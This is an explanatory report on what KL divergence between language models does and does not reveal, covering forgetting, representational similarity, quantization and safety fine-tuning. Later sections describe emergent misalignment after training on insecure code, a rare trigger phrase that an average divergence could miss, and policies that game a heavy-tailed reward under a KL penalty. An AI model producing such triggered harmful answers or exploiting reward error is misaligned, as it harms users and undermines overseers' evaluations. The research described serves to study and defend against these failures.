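Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at things it could do before. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the base model predicts how much the fine-tuned model forgets. They measure the divergence on prompts from the new task, so the prediction needs no data from earlier tasks.

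"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" compares two methods of training Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and rewards the correct ones, here without a KL penalty. The paper measures forgetting as the drop in performance on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

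To compare possible predictors of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a smaller test with a simple image classifier. The old task was to recognise clothing. The new task was to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so many different output distributions were fully correct. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

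| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

For the language models, the forward divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the measurements, but other causes of forgetting could also weaken it.

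Shenfeld and colleagues also used the classifier to test more directly whether a smaller divergence reduces forgetting. Suppose the base model gives the correct digits a combined probability of 0.8. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to one produces a reverse divergence of −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats. Training the model to always choose one correct digit that started at 0.16 produces 1.83 nats, with no gain in accuracy. The researchers trained a model on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, and it forgot even less than the models trained with reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation, because they changed the target distribution while keeping the supervised training method.

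The theory does not exactly match the measurements. The proof that reinforcement learning finds a nearby solution concerns the reverse divergence and a simplified family of models, but the forward divergence was the best predictor of damage to old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they cannot yet explain why a larger shift on the new task causes this damage.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, with similar or better accuracy on the new task. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. The reduction in forgetting came from training on the model's own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the researchers generated new examples from the model at the start of each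 epoch (one pass through the training prompts).

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) complicates the link between divergence and forgetting. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with supervised fine-tuning, then trained the resulting model further with reinforcement learning. The final model diverged more from the base model than the supervised model did, but it kept more of its earlier abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads in the base model's circuit for chemistry questions, compared with 52% for the supervised model.

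This result counts against the idea that the model whose predictions moved least on old tasks must have kept the most ability. It does not directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who measured the divergence on the new task, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old tasks. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also studied only one model, and they started reinforcement learning from the supervised model instead of the base model. On the evidence so far, divergence on the new task is useful for comparing training runs with the same base model and task, but it cannot replace a test of the old abilities.

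### Would the divergence reveal what a model was trained on?

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave traces that show up on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had taught them false facts, risky advice, a secret word or, through lists of numbers, a preference for cats.

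The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of web text. They took the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, then averaged it over all samples. To find which tokens an average difference represents, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model name them. For the model fine-tuned to love cats, these tokens included "cat" and "kitty". They also added the average differences to the fine-tuned models' activations during ordinary chats. When they did this with the cat model and asked for a joke about a barista, it produced one about cat coffee.

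An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad subject of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, so the traces may be much weaker in models with more varied training.

The output divergence on the same web text would probably not have been zero. When the researchers removed the average difference from the activations, the fine-tuned models predicted unrelated text better, so the difference must have been changing some next-token distributions. But a researcher looking only at the mean divergence could easily have overlooked the change. If the divergence were 0.5 nats at each of the first five tokens in a passage and 0.005 at each of the other 507, the mean would be just under 0.01.

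Averaging over texts also affects the two measures differently. A small shift in the same direction on every text remains in the average activation difference, while shifts that vary from text to text largely cancel. Both kinds of shift add to the average divergence, but a consistent shift a tenth as large as the varying ones contributes only about a hundredth as much if the model is equally sensitive to both.

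Even a clearly raised divergence would not have shown that the change involved cats, because it is a single number. A researcher might have found this from the full distributions by averaging the change in each token's log-probability over many texts and listing the tokens that gained most. If the log-probability of "cat" rose slightly everywhere, "cat" could appear near the top of that list even with a very small KL divergence.

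## Does a small divergence mean that two models have similar representations?

If two models meet a fairly mild condition and give the same next-token distribution for every text, an invertible linear map takes one model's final hidden states to the other's. If their distributions are only almost the same, there may be no linear map that comes close to matching their hidden states, however small the KL divergence is.

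The natural standard for similarity is whether a linear map relates the two models' representations, because a linear change of coordinates cannot be detected from the outputs. Such a change also leaves the same information available to a linear probe.

### Identical distributions

Let x be one model's normalised last hidden state on some text, and w(v) its unembedding vector for token v. Let x′ and w′(v) be the same quantities in the other model. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their logits:

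log( p(a) / p(b) ) = x · ( w(a) − w(b) )

If the models give the same distribution, this must equal x′ · ( w′(a) − w′(b) ) for every pair of tokens. Suppose that the hidden states have n entries. Choose one token b and n other tokens, and let D be the matrix whose columns are the differences w(a) − w(b). With D′ for the second model, the equations become Dᵀx = D′ᵀx′. If D is invertible, then

x = A x′, with A = (Dᵀ)⁻¹D′ᵀ

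The matrix A depends only on the unembeddings, so it is the same for every text.

The argument needs an assumption called the diversity condition. The differences between unembedding vectors must span all n dimensions, so that some choice of tokens makes D invertible. This requires at least n + 1 tokens, and language models usually have many more. The hidden states that the model produces on different texts must also span all n dimensions, which makes A invertible. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider the condition easy to satisfy for GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens.

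The toy model meets the condition on the unembedding. It assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the log-ratio is log 7 between A and C and log 2 between B and C. These ratios give two equations in two unknowns, and the only solution is the normalised hidden state (1.4, 0.2).

*All or None* (2024) gives an example where the condition fails. Three tokens have the unembedding vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), which differ only in their second entry. The first entry of the hidden state adds the same amount to every logit, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. A second model can add a wavy function to that entry and still make the same predictions, even though no linear map connects the two models' hidden states.

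An ablation or a patch normally leaves the unembedding unchanged, so D equals D′ and A is the identity matrix. If the unembedding differences span all the dimensions, a divergence of exactly zero then means that the intervention did not change the normalised last hidden state at that position.

The two models can have different architectures, but their final hidden states must have the same number of entries. The result also applies only to those final hidden states. Nielsen and colleagues describe proving a similar theorem for earlier layers as an open problem.

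### Nearly identical distributions

The 2025 paper proves that the result does not survive a small difference between the distributions. For any divergence above zero, however small, there are two models at least that close whose hidden states are far from linearly related. The main construction works as follows:

1. Give every token an unembedding vector of the same length ρ, each in a different direction.
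2. Let the hidden state for each text point most nearly towards the vector of one token, which becomes the model's top prediction.
3. Build a second model by exchanging the unembedding vectors among the tokens. Move each hidden state along with its top token's vector, so that its length and its angle to that vector stay the same.
4. Increase ρ in both models without changing the hidden states.

For every text, both models assign the highest probability to the same token. As ρ grows, they give that token nearly all the probability, and the divergence tends to zero. The hidden states do not depend on ρ, so they remain just as dissimilar.

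Suppose, for example, that the vocabulary is "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus", and that there are four equally common contexts, each with a different most likely token. In the first model, the unembedding vectors of these tokens point right, up, left and down, respectively. The hidden state for each context has length 1 and points in the same direction as the vector of its most likely token. The second model is the same as the first, except that the vectors of "dog" and "car" are swapped, and so are the hidden states of the two contexts where those tokens are most likely.

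In the "cat" context, the first model's logits are ρ for "cat", 0 for "dog" and "bus", and −ρ for "car". The second model has the same logits except that "dog" and "car" trade places. The other three contexts work out the same way, and the divergence is

KL(p||q) = ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ))

| Length of the unembedding vectors, ρ | Probability of the top token | KL divergence (nats) | Logit distance |
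|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 | 14.1 |
| 15 | 0.9999994 | 0.0000046 | 21.2 |

No linear map turns the first model's hidden states into the second's. In the first model, the states for "cat" and "car" point in opposite directions and add up to zero, so any linear map would send them to two states that also add up to zero. In the second model, the states for "cat" and "car" are at right angles, so their sum is not zero.

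The difference would matter to anyone using a linear probe. In the first model, a straight line separates the contexts for the two animals from those for the two vehicles. In the second, the animals lie to the left and right and the vehicles above and below, so no straight line separates them. This is true at every value of ρ, including those where the divergence between the models is negligible.

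Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind and measured the similarity of their hidden states by the mean canonical correlation. To calculate it, they found a pair of directions, one in each model, along which the positions of the hidden states correlate as strongly as possible. They then repeated the search for further pairs and averaged the correlations. The result is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the two sets of hidden states. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001 nats, but the mean canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001.

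### The role of very small probabilities

The final hidden state determines the log-ratios between all the tokens, including those the model would almost never produce, but the KL divergence gives the improbable ones almost no weight. In the example with ρ = 10, the probability of "dog" in the "cat" context is about 0.000045 in the first model and 0.000000002 in the second. The two log-probabilities differ by 10 nats, but this adds only 0.00045 nats to the divergence.

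Something similar happens in a language model whenever only a few next tokens are plausible. Determining a hidden state with 768 entries takes 768 independent log-ratios, and most of these ratios may involve tokens with negligible probability. Different texts make different tokens likely, so a low average divergence on varied text constrains the models more than a low divergence at a single position.

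A low training loss does not guarantee similar representations either. If every input in a dataset has exactly one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss even if their hidden states are far from linearly related. Ordinary text does not quite meet this condition, because the same context can have several continuations, and a model with a low loss has to spread its probability over them.

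Even with a fixed unembedding, as in an ablation, a confident prediction can hide a sizeable change in the hidden state.

### The logit distance

In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues propose a measure that counts every token equally. To calculate it, one first centres each model's logits by subtracting their average over the vocabulary, which removes the constant that the softmax ignores. With u(v) and u′(v) for the centred logits of the two models,

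(logit distance)² = average over texts of Σ ( u(v) − u′(v) )²

For the ablation in the toy model, the centred logits differ by about 0.59, −0.15 and −0.44. Their squares add up to 0.56, so the logit distance is about 0.75.

The squared logit distance at one position equals the number of tokens times the variance from the half-variance formula, computed with all tokens weighted equally instead of by their probabilities. In the four-token example, this distance is 2ρ², so it grows while the divergence shrinks.

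Nielsen and colleagues prove an inequality in each direction. The first restates the earlier bound of half the summed squared logit changes, so a small logit distance always implies a small divergence:

(logit distance)² ≥ 2 · KL(p||q)

The reverse requires a minimum probability t, below 1/3, such that neither model ever gives any token less than t. Then

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 log(t)² / t) · KL(p||q)

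In the toy ablation, twice the divergence is 0.17, the squared logit distance is 0.56, and the upper limit with t = 0.1 is about 18.

The upper limit is almost useless with a realistic vocabulary. Among 50,000 tokens, the least likely one can have a probability of at most 1/50,000. Even if t has this most favourable value, the factor in front of the divergence is about 23 million. The divergence would therefore have to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats to guarantee a squared logit distance of at most 1. The numerical errors in llama.cpp's comparison of two number formats were more than a thousand times larger than that.

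Even this calculation is generous, because t can equal 1/50,000 only if both models give every token the same probability, which makes the divergence zero. If the least likely token had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the divergence would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ nats.

A better proof could not improve the limit much. If one model gives a token twice the probability that another does, the two log-probabilities differ by 0.69 however rare the token is, but the resulting divergence shrinks in proportion to the token's probability. Nielsen and colleagues use a two-outcome example of this kind to show that the factor 1/t has to remain in the limit, apart from logarithmic terms. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same weakness.

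### What a small logit distance guarantees

A squared distance of 1 is a strict requirement when the sum runs over 50,000 tokens, since it allows a typical logit to differ by only about 0.004. How large a distance is acceptable depends on how much the logits vary from text to text. Nielsen and colleagues prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − (logit distance)² / (n · μ)

Here n is again the number of entries in the hidden state. The logits can vary in at most n independent directions, and μ is their variance in the direction where they vary least. For example, if n is 768 and μ is 10, a squared logit distance of 768 guarantees a mean canonical correlation of at least 0.9. The KL divergence would still have to be below 0.00003 nats to guarantee that distance in the most favourable case, and below about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ nats if the minimum probability is 10⁻¹⁰.

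Another of their theorems concerns concepts. Suppose that a linear probe with a softmax reads the probabilities of some concept's values exactly from the first model's hidden states. A probe of the same form on the second model can then match those probabilities with an average KL divergence of at most

½ · c² · (logit distance)²

The number c depends on how the probe's weights combine the unembedding vectors. If a concept lies along a direction that has little effect on any logit, the probe needs large weights, so c is large and the guarantee is weak.

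A high canonical correlation does not guarantee similar predictions either. In the four-token example, we could rotate every hidden state of the first model 45 degrees clockwise and every unembedding vector 45 degrees anticlockwise. The canonical correlations with the original would be 1 for both the hidden states and the unembedding vectors, but each hidden state would now point towards the wrong token. Nielsen and colleagues therefore also define a dissimilarity that measures how far x is from Ax′, averaged over all the choices of tokens from which one could calculate A. Under a slightly stronger form of the diversity condition, this dissimilarity is zero exactly when the two models make the same predictions.

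### The distillation experiments

To see whether the choice of measure matters in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained student models to imitate a teacher. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution. Others minimised the squared logit distance or the sum of the absolute logit differences. The researchers trained five teachers on each of three datasets, and five students of each kind for every teacher:

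- The synthetic dataset has seven classes of points arranged in spirals, and the models' final hidden states have only two entries.
- CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 categories. The hidden states have 50 entries, and the student is a smaller network than the teacher.
- SUB contains artificially generated pictures of 33 species of birds. In each picture one attribute has been altered, such as the colour of the crest. The hidden states have 10 entries.

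All the figures in the table come from test data.

| Dataset | What the student minimised | Label accuracy | KL from the teacher | Logit distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.046 | 77 | 0.580 |
| Synthetic | Absolute logit differences | 99.9% | 0.006 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic | Squared logit distance | 99.9% | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 |
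| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit differences | 49.2% | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit distance | 49.3% | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.763 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 92.9% | 0.645 | 373 | 0.417 |
| SUB | Absolute logit differences | 92.2% | 0.151 | 34 | 0.993 |
| SUB | Squared logit distance | 91.9% | 0.173 | 32 | 0.994 |

The clearest comparison is on CIFAR-100. All three kinds of student were about 1.3 nats from the teacher by KL divergence, with the KL-trained students very slightly closer. Yet the KL-trained students' hidden states were much less similar to the teacher's than the other students' were. The divergence therefore did not determine how similar the representations were. But 1.3 nats is large, so this result doesn't show what happens when the divergence is small.

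On the other two datasets, the students trained on logits also had a much lower KL divergence on the test data, so their hidden states may have been more similar to the teacher's because they imitated the teacher better overall. The synthetic dataset comes closest to the case in the theorem, because the KL-trained students there had a fairly small divergence and nearly perfect accuracy, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.58.

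In a test with concept probes on SUB, both the species and the altered attribute could be read from the hidden states the teacher had learned. A linear classifier identified the attribute with 92% accuracy. The accuracy was 75% for students trained on absolute differences between logits and 72% for those trained on squared differences. For the KL-trained students it was 5.5%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing, although they identified the species slightly better than the teacher did.

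Nielsen and colleagues also varied the number of entries in the students' hidden states. The KL-trained students matched the teacher's accuracy on species with only three entries, while the other students needed at least six. Adding entries hardly improved the KL-trained students' performance on attributes. These results fit the explanation that the KL-trained students learned to pick the right species and ignored much of the structure in the unlikely ones. Still, their divergence of 0.645 nats was not small, and a linear classifier can miss information that a nonlinear one would detect.

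### How common are such cases?

The theorem shows that two models can have a small divergence and very dissimilar representations, but not that training often produces such models. The proof uses freely chosen hidden states and unembeddings, whereas trained models learn theirs by gradient descent from similar starting points on similar data.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in trained models. They repeatedly trained a classifier with two-dimensional hidden states on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten categories. The cluster of hidden states for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships in one run, and between those for automobiles and horses in another. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This resembles the exchange of vectors in the construction, but the models' KL divergence was about 1.1 nats,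 so their predictions were not close. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten clusters, and which categories are neighbors may matter less in a model with thousands of dimensions.

Larger models may be less prone to the problem. Another experiment in the 2025 paper used synthetic data to compare networks with layers 16 to 256 units wide, with 20 random seeds for each width. Wider networks had more similar hidden states across seeds, and their output distributions were also closer according to a distance that the paper introduces. The 2026 paper acknowledges that other researchers have found linear similarity between models trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and suggests that something else, such as the early phase of training, may help to produce it.

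Nielsen and colleagues leave experiments on language models to future work. Some results from earlier in this report are consistent with the theorem but don't test it directly. Picozzi found that language models agreed more closely in their output geometry than in their hidden states, but he used cosine distances, which a linear map can change. Sparse autoencoders trained on the KL divergence preserved GPT-2's output while altering its later activations, but these were at intermediate layers, which the theorem does not cover.

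A direct test would be to take pairs of language models with a small divergence, fit a linear map from one model's final hidden states to the other's on some texts, and measure the remaining error on different texts. Including pairs with equal divergences but different logit distances would show whether the logit distance predicts the error better than the divergence does.

A large logit distance may also be unimportant. Many tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary almost never occur in a given kind of text, and a model may have learned little about their relative probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues warn that a student trained to match these tokens' logits may learn noise. If two models differ only in these logits, they can behave the same way on nearly every prompt, and someone who needs only the predictions can mostly ignore the difference. The difference matters more to someone who wants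 to transfer a probe or a steering vector from one model to the other, because the relevant direction may depend on those logits.

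## When do the divergence and behaviour come apart?

Suppose a model is describing a house and gives "big" a probability of 0.9 and "large" 0.05. If an intervention exchanges these two probabilities and leaves the rest alone, the divergence is

0.9 · log(0.9/0.05) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.9) ≈ 2.46 nats

This is more than five times the mean divergence of the 2-bit version of Llama 3 8B, but the description means almost the same as before. Now suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45. Exchanging these probabilities costs only

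0.55 · log(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 · log(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.02 nats

but it reverses the most likely answer. If the model always outputs its most probable token, everyone who asks will now get the opposite advice.

KL divergence treats tokens as unrelated labels, so a change of wording can produce a larger divergence than a change of meaning. If the only change is that probability moves from "big" to "large", adding the two tokens' probabilities together before the comparison would reduce the divergence to zero, but someone would have to decide which tokens are interchangeable in each context.

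A mean can also hide a rare change. If fine-tuning produces a divergence of 10 nats on one prompt in a million and zero on the rest, the mean is only 0.00001 nats. The rare prompt might contain a phrase that triggers harmful behaviour. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, and without it the measured divergence is exactly zero. Test texts can leave out common inputs too. An average over encyclopedia articles may be a poor guide to how a chat model handles requests for medical advice.

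Small changes can build up over a long response. Suppose a model writing a program has a 0.0001 probability of making a fatal error at each token, and quantization raises this to 0.001. The divergence is about 0.0007 nats per token, half the mean for 8-bit quantization of Llama 3. But over 1,000 tokens, the probability of at least one error rises from 10% to 63%.

### Compressed models with the same accuracy but different answers

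Compressed models are a good test case because they are meant to behave like the original while using fewer resources. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared six quantization methods on seven question-answering tasks. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original's. But many individual answers, up to 13.6%, switched between right and wrong with every method except one that used 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

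Dutta and colleagues use the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices to explain why compressed models gain about as many right answers as they lose. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 2 70B had an average gap of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit quantization method changed 5% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones.

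Suppose the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At those rates, the changed model gets 30 of these wrong, and it gives a different answer to about 53 of the 400 questions the original got wrong. If 40% of those 53 answers change to the right option, it gains 21 correct answers. With four options, chance would give a third, and the actual share is usually higher. Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, although 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

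The KL divergence tracked these changes closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of switched answers on MMLU. How much the changes mattered to users is less clear. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored by GPT-4, the original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10 and its compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Some compressed versions of smaller models scored higher than the originals, which Dutta and colleagues attributed to noise in the scoring. The same noise could explain some of the lower scores.

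### How many tokens does a given divergence change?

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or deliberately perturbed copies. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the mean total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

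For a given model and text, the share of changed tokens grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. This fits the quadratic approximation, in which the divergence grows with the square of a small intervention, while the gap between the top two logits changes in proportion to it. Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens. In versions of Gemma 3 trained to tolerate quantization, the divergence was 29% to 57% of its value under ordinary quantization, but the share of changed tokens was 55% to 77% of its value.

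The number of changed tokens for a given divergence also varied about fourfold between combinations of model and text. Most of this variation arises because the divergence can be spread evenly or concentrated at a few positions. For example, two texts can both have a mean divergence of 0.01 nats. If every position in the first text has 0.01 nats, the total variation at each is typically about 0.05, so the top token changes at roughly 5% of positions. If one position in a hundred in the second text has 1 nat and the rest have none, the top token can change at no more than 1% of positions. Solutions to mathematics problems resemble the second text, because the model gives nearly all the probability to a single token at most positions.

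Published KL divergences are hard to compare across models and texts. Felicio looked at pairs of model copies whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. For the same model and text, the copy with the lower divergence had a larger share of changed tokens in only 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, this happened in 10.8% of pairs with KL divergence and 1.3% with total variation.

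The difference matters in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. Total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4% when both models always chose their top token. KL divergence predictions were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and 18% to 22% on code.

Felicio registered some predictions before collecting the data for two further tests. The ratio of changed tokens to total variation stayed close to 1 on a new set of programming problems for all eight models tested, but fell to about 0.91 on code for one model outside the original study. The study did not cover fine-tuned models in general, and fine-tuning may not change a model in the nearly random way that compression does.

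### Does a lower divergence mean better answers?

Even the number of changed tokens doesn't determine whether a model gets better or worse. Felicio compared two pruning methods, which set some of a model's weights to zero, on Gemma-3-4B. At a divergence of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems, the two methods changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

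In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the divergence can rank quantized versions of the same model. They measured it on Wikipedia text and compared it with average scores on tests that included programming, mathematics, tool use and following instructions. The table gives the rank correlation between the divergence and the average score, with the number of versions in brackets. A useful measure would have a strongly negative correlation.

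| Versions compared | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28) | −0.86 (41) |
| Low divergence only | 0.00 (17) | −0.24 (16) |
| At least 99% of the original's score | −0.07 (18) | −0.23 (22) |

The divergence identified badly damaged versions but was little help in choosing between good ones. Using the median, the 99th percentile or top-1 agreement instead made little difference, and neither did measuring the divergence only on responses.

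The second row is partly circular, because Nikolić and colleagues set the cut-off for a low divergence where the correlation was no longer significant. The third row avoids this, but its scores are so close together that chance variation in the tests could hide a real relationship. Each group also has only around 20 versions, which is too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

They explain the result by separating the number of changed outcomes from their direction. If a quantized model solves G problems that the original failed, and fails L that the original solved, then on a test with N problems

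change in score = (G − L) / N

The divergence tracks the total number of changed outcomes (G + L) much better than the net change (G − L). Among the low-divergence versions of Qwen, its rank correlation was 0.94 with the total number of changed outcomes but −0.14 with the share that were improvements. If 100 of 1,000 outcomes change, the score stays the same when 50 are improvements and falls by four percentage points when 30 are improvements and 70 are losses.

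The divergence on an individual problem did not predict success any better. When exactly one of two versions solved a programming problem, it was the version with the lower divergence on that problem in only 42% to 49% of cases. Nikolić and colleagues work at ByteShape, which published one of the two versions in every pair, so an independent replication would be valuable.

In long reasoning, where a change occurs may matter more than its average size. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a 3-bit model with its 16-bit original and found the highest divergences where the 3-bit model wrote words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and the lowest at mathematical and formatting tokens. An extra "Wait" can start a new line of reasoning, so one changed token may alter the hundreds that follow. At such points, probability is often spread over several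 possible next tokens, which by itself raises the divergence.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In 2025 researchers found that training a model to write code with hidden security flaws could also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty prevents it (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets, with and without a penalty on its divergence from the original model, and calculated the penalty on the fine-tuning data. The table shows the percentage of responses that an AI judge rated as coherent but misaligned.

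| Training data | General questions: no penalty | General questions: KL penalty | Trained subject: no penalty | Trained subject: KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty reduced broad misbehaviour by more than 90% in every case, although it applied only to the narrow training data. It also reduced the narrow behaviour by 31% to 62%, which Kaczér and colleagues consider a drawback because the same restriction could stop a model from learning harmless tasks. On algebra problems that swapped the meanings of the operators, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but the penalised model scored 1% or less. The penalty did not hurt performance on the more realistic task of answering questions in Faroese.

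A different defence mixed in 5% of ordinary training examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. This reduced broad misbehaviour by 94% on average and left the narrow behaviour about as strong as before. A model can therefore change a great deal on its training subject without changing much elsewhere. The penalty results show that limiting the divergence can help, but they don't show that its size predicts how badly a model will misbehave. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the general test had only eight questions, each in three formats.

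A fine-tuned model's behaviour also depends on the test prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models in 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, then scored their responses to 822 chat prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They also measured the distance between each prompt's activations in the original model and the average for the training prompts. Responses tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The correlation is for groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so distance probably predicts individual responses less well.

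If the divergence follows the same pattern, an average over prompts unlike the training data will understate the change. But a prompt's subject may not be enough to identify risky prompts. When Li and colleagues rewrote the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, broad misbehaviour fell by an average of 52.5% even though the content was the same. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that other minor properties of the data also matter. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to remove the misbehaviour almost at once.

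Studies of safety training have measured the divergence on more relevant inputs. *DataShield* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on harmless examples that its method had rated as either likely or unlikely to weaken their safety training. On harmful requests, models trained on the low-risk examples stayed very close to the original, while those trained on the high-risk examples diverged substantially, especially in the first few tokens. The divergence separated safer from less safe training data here because it was measured on requests that the safety training was meant to cover.

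A low divergence can also be a bad sign if the reference model had no safety training. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on telecommunications data with base models of this kind. On harmful prompts, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and then fell quickly. The paper concludes that the safety training affected only the start of the response. But, as with base and chat models, the later predictions may agree only because both models are given the same preceding tokens.

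*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with both a safe and an unsafe reference. The shift towards the unsafe model was largest in the first few tokens but also considerable at some later ones, so checking only the first few could miss part of it.

Some training methods apply the KL penalty only where it seems to matter most. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) calculates it on a separate set of safety prompts, and *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) restricts it to tokens relevant to safety. This leaves the model freer to change elsewhere, but protects only the behaviour that the chosen prompts or tokens represent.

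### Catastrophic Goodhart

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback is meant to keep the model's responses in the range where the reward is more likely to be accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail. The paper treats the reward as the true value of a response plus an error. If the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies (ways for the model to respond) have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

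A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Let F(t) be the probability that the original model produces a response with a reward above t. The proof constructs a new policy that produces such responses with probability c/t, for some fixed number c, and otherwise behaves like the original. These responses alone contribute at least c to the average reward, because each is worth more than t. When t is large, the divergence is approximately

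KL(q||p) ≈ (c/t) · log( (c/t) / F(t) )

This is the reverse divergence, with the new policy q first. The table compares a heavy tail, F(t) = 1/t³, with an exponential one, F(t) = e^(−t). With c = 10, the average reward rises by about 15 for the heavy tail and 10 for the exponential one, whatever the value of t.

| Reward threshold, t | Responses above it under the new policy | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the exponential tail (nats) |
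|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, extreme responses become rare so slowly as the threshold rises that making them more common takes fewer and fewer nats. With the exponential tail, the number of nats needed levels off at 10. The forward divergence would give no protection with either tail, since it is only about 0.001 nats for both at a threshold of 10,000.

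If the true value is not heavy-tailed, its average can hardly change when the divergence is close to zero. The new policy then earns an enormous reward but is no better than the original model. In the name "catastrophic Goodhart", "catastrophic" refers to this complete failure to improve, and "Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

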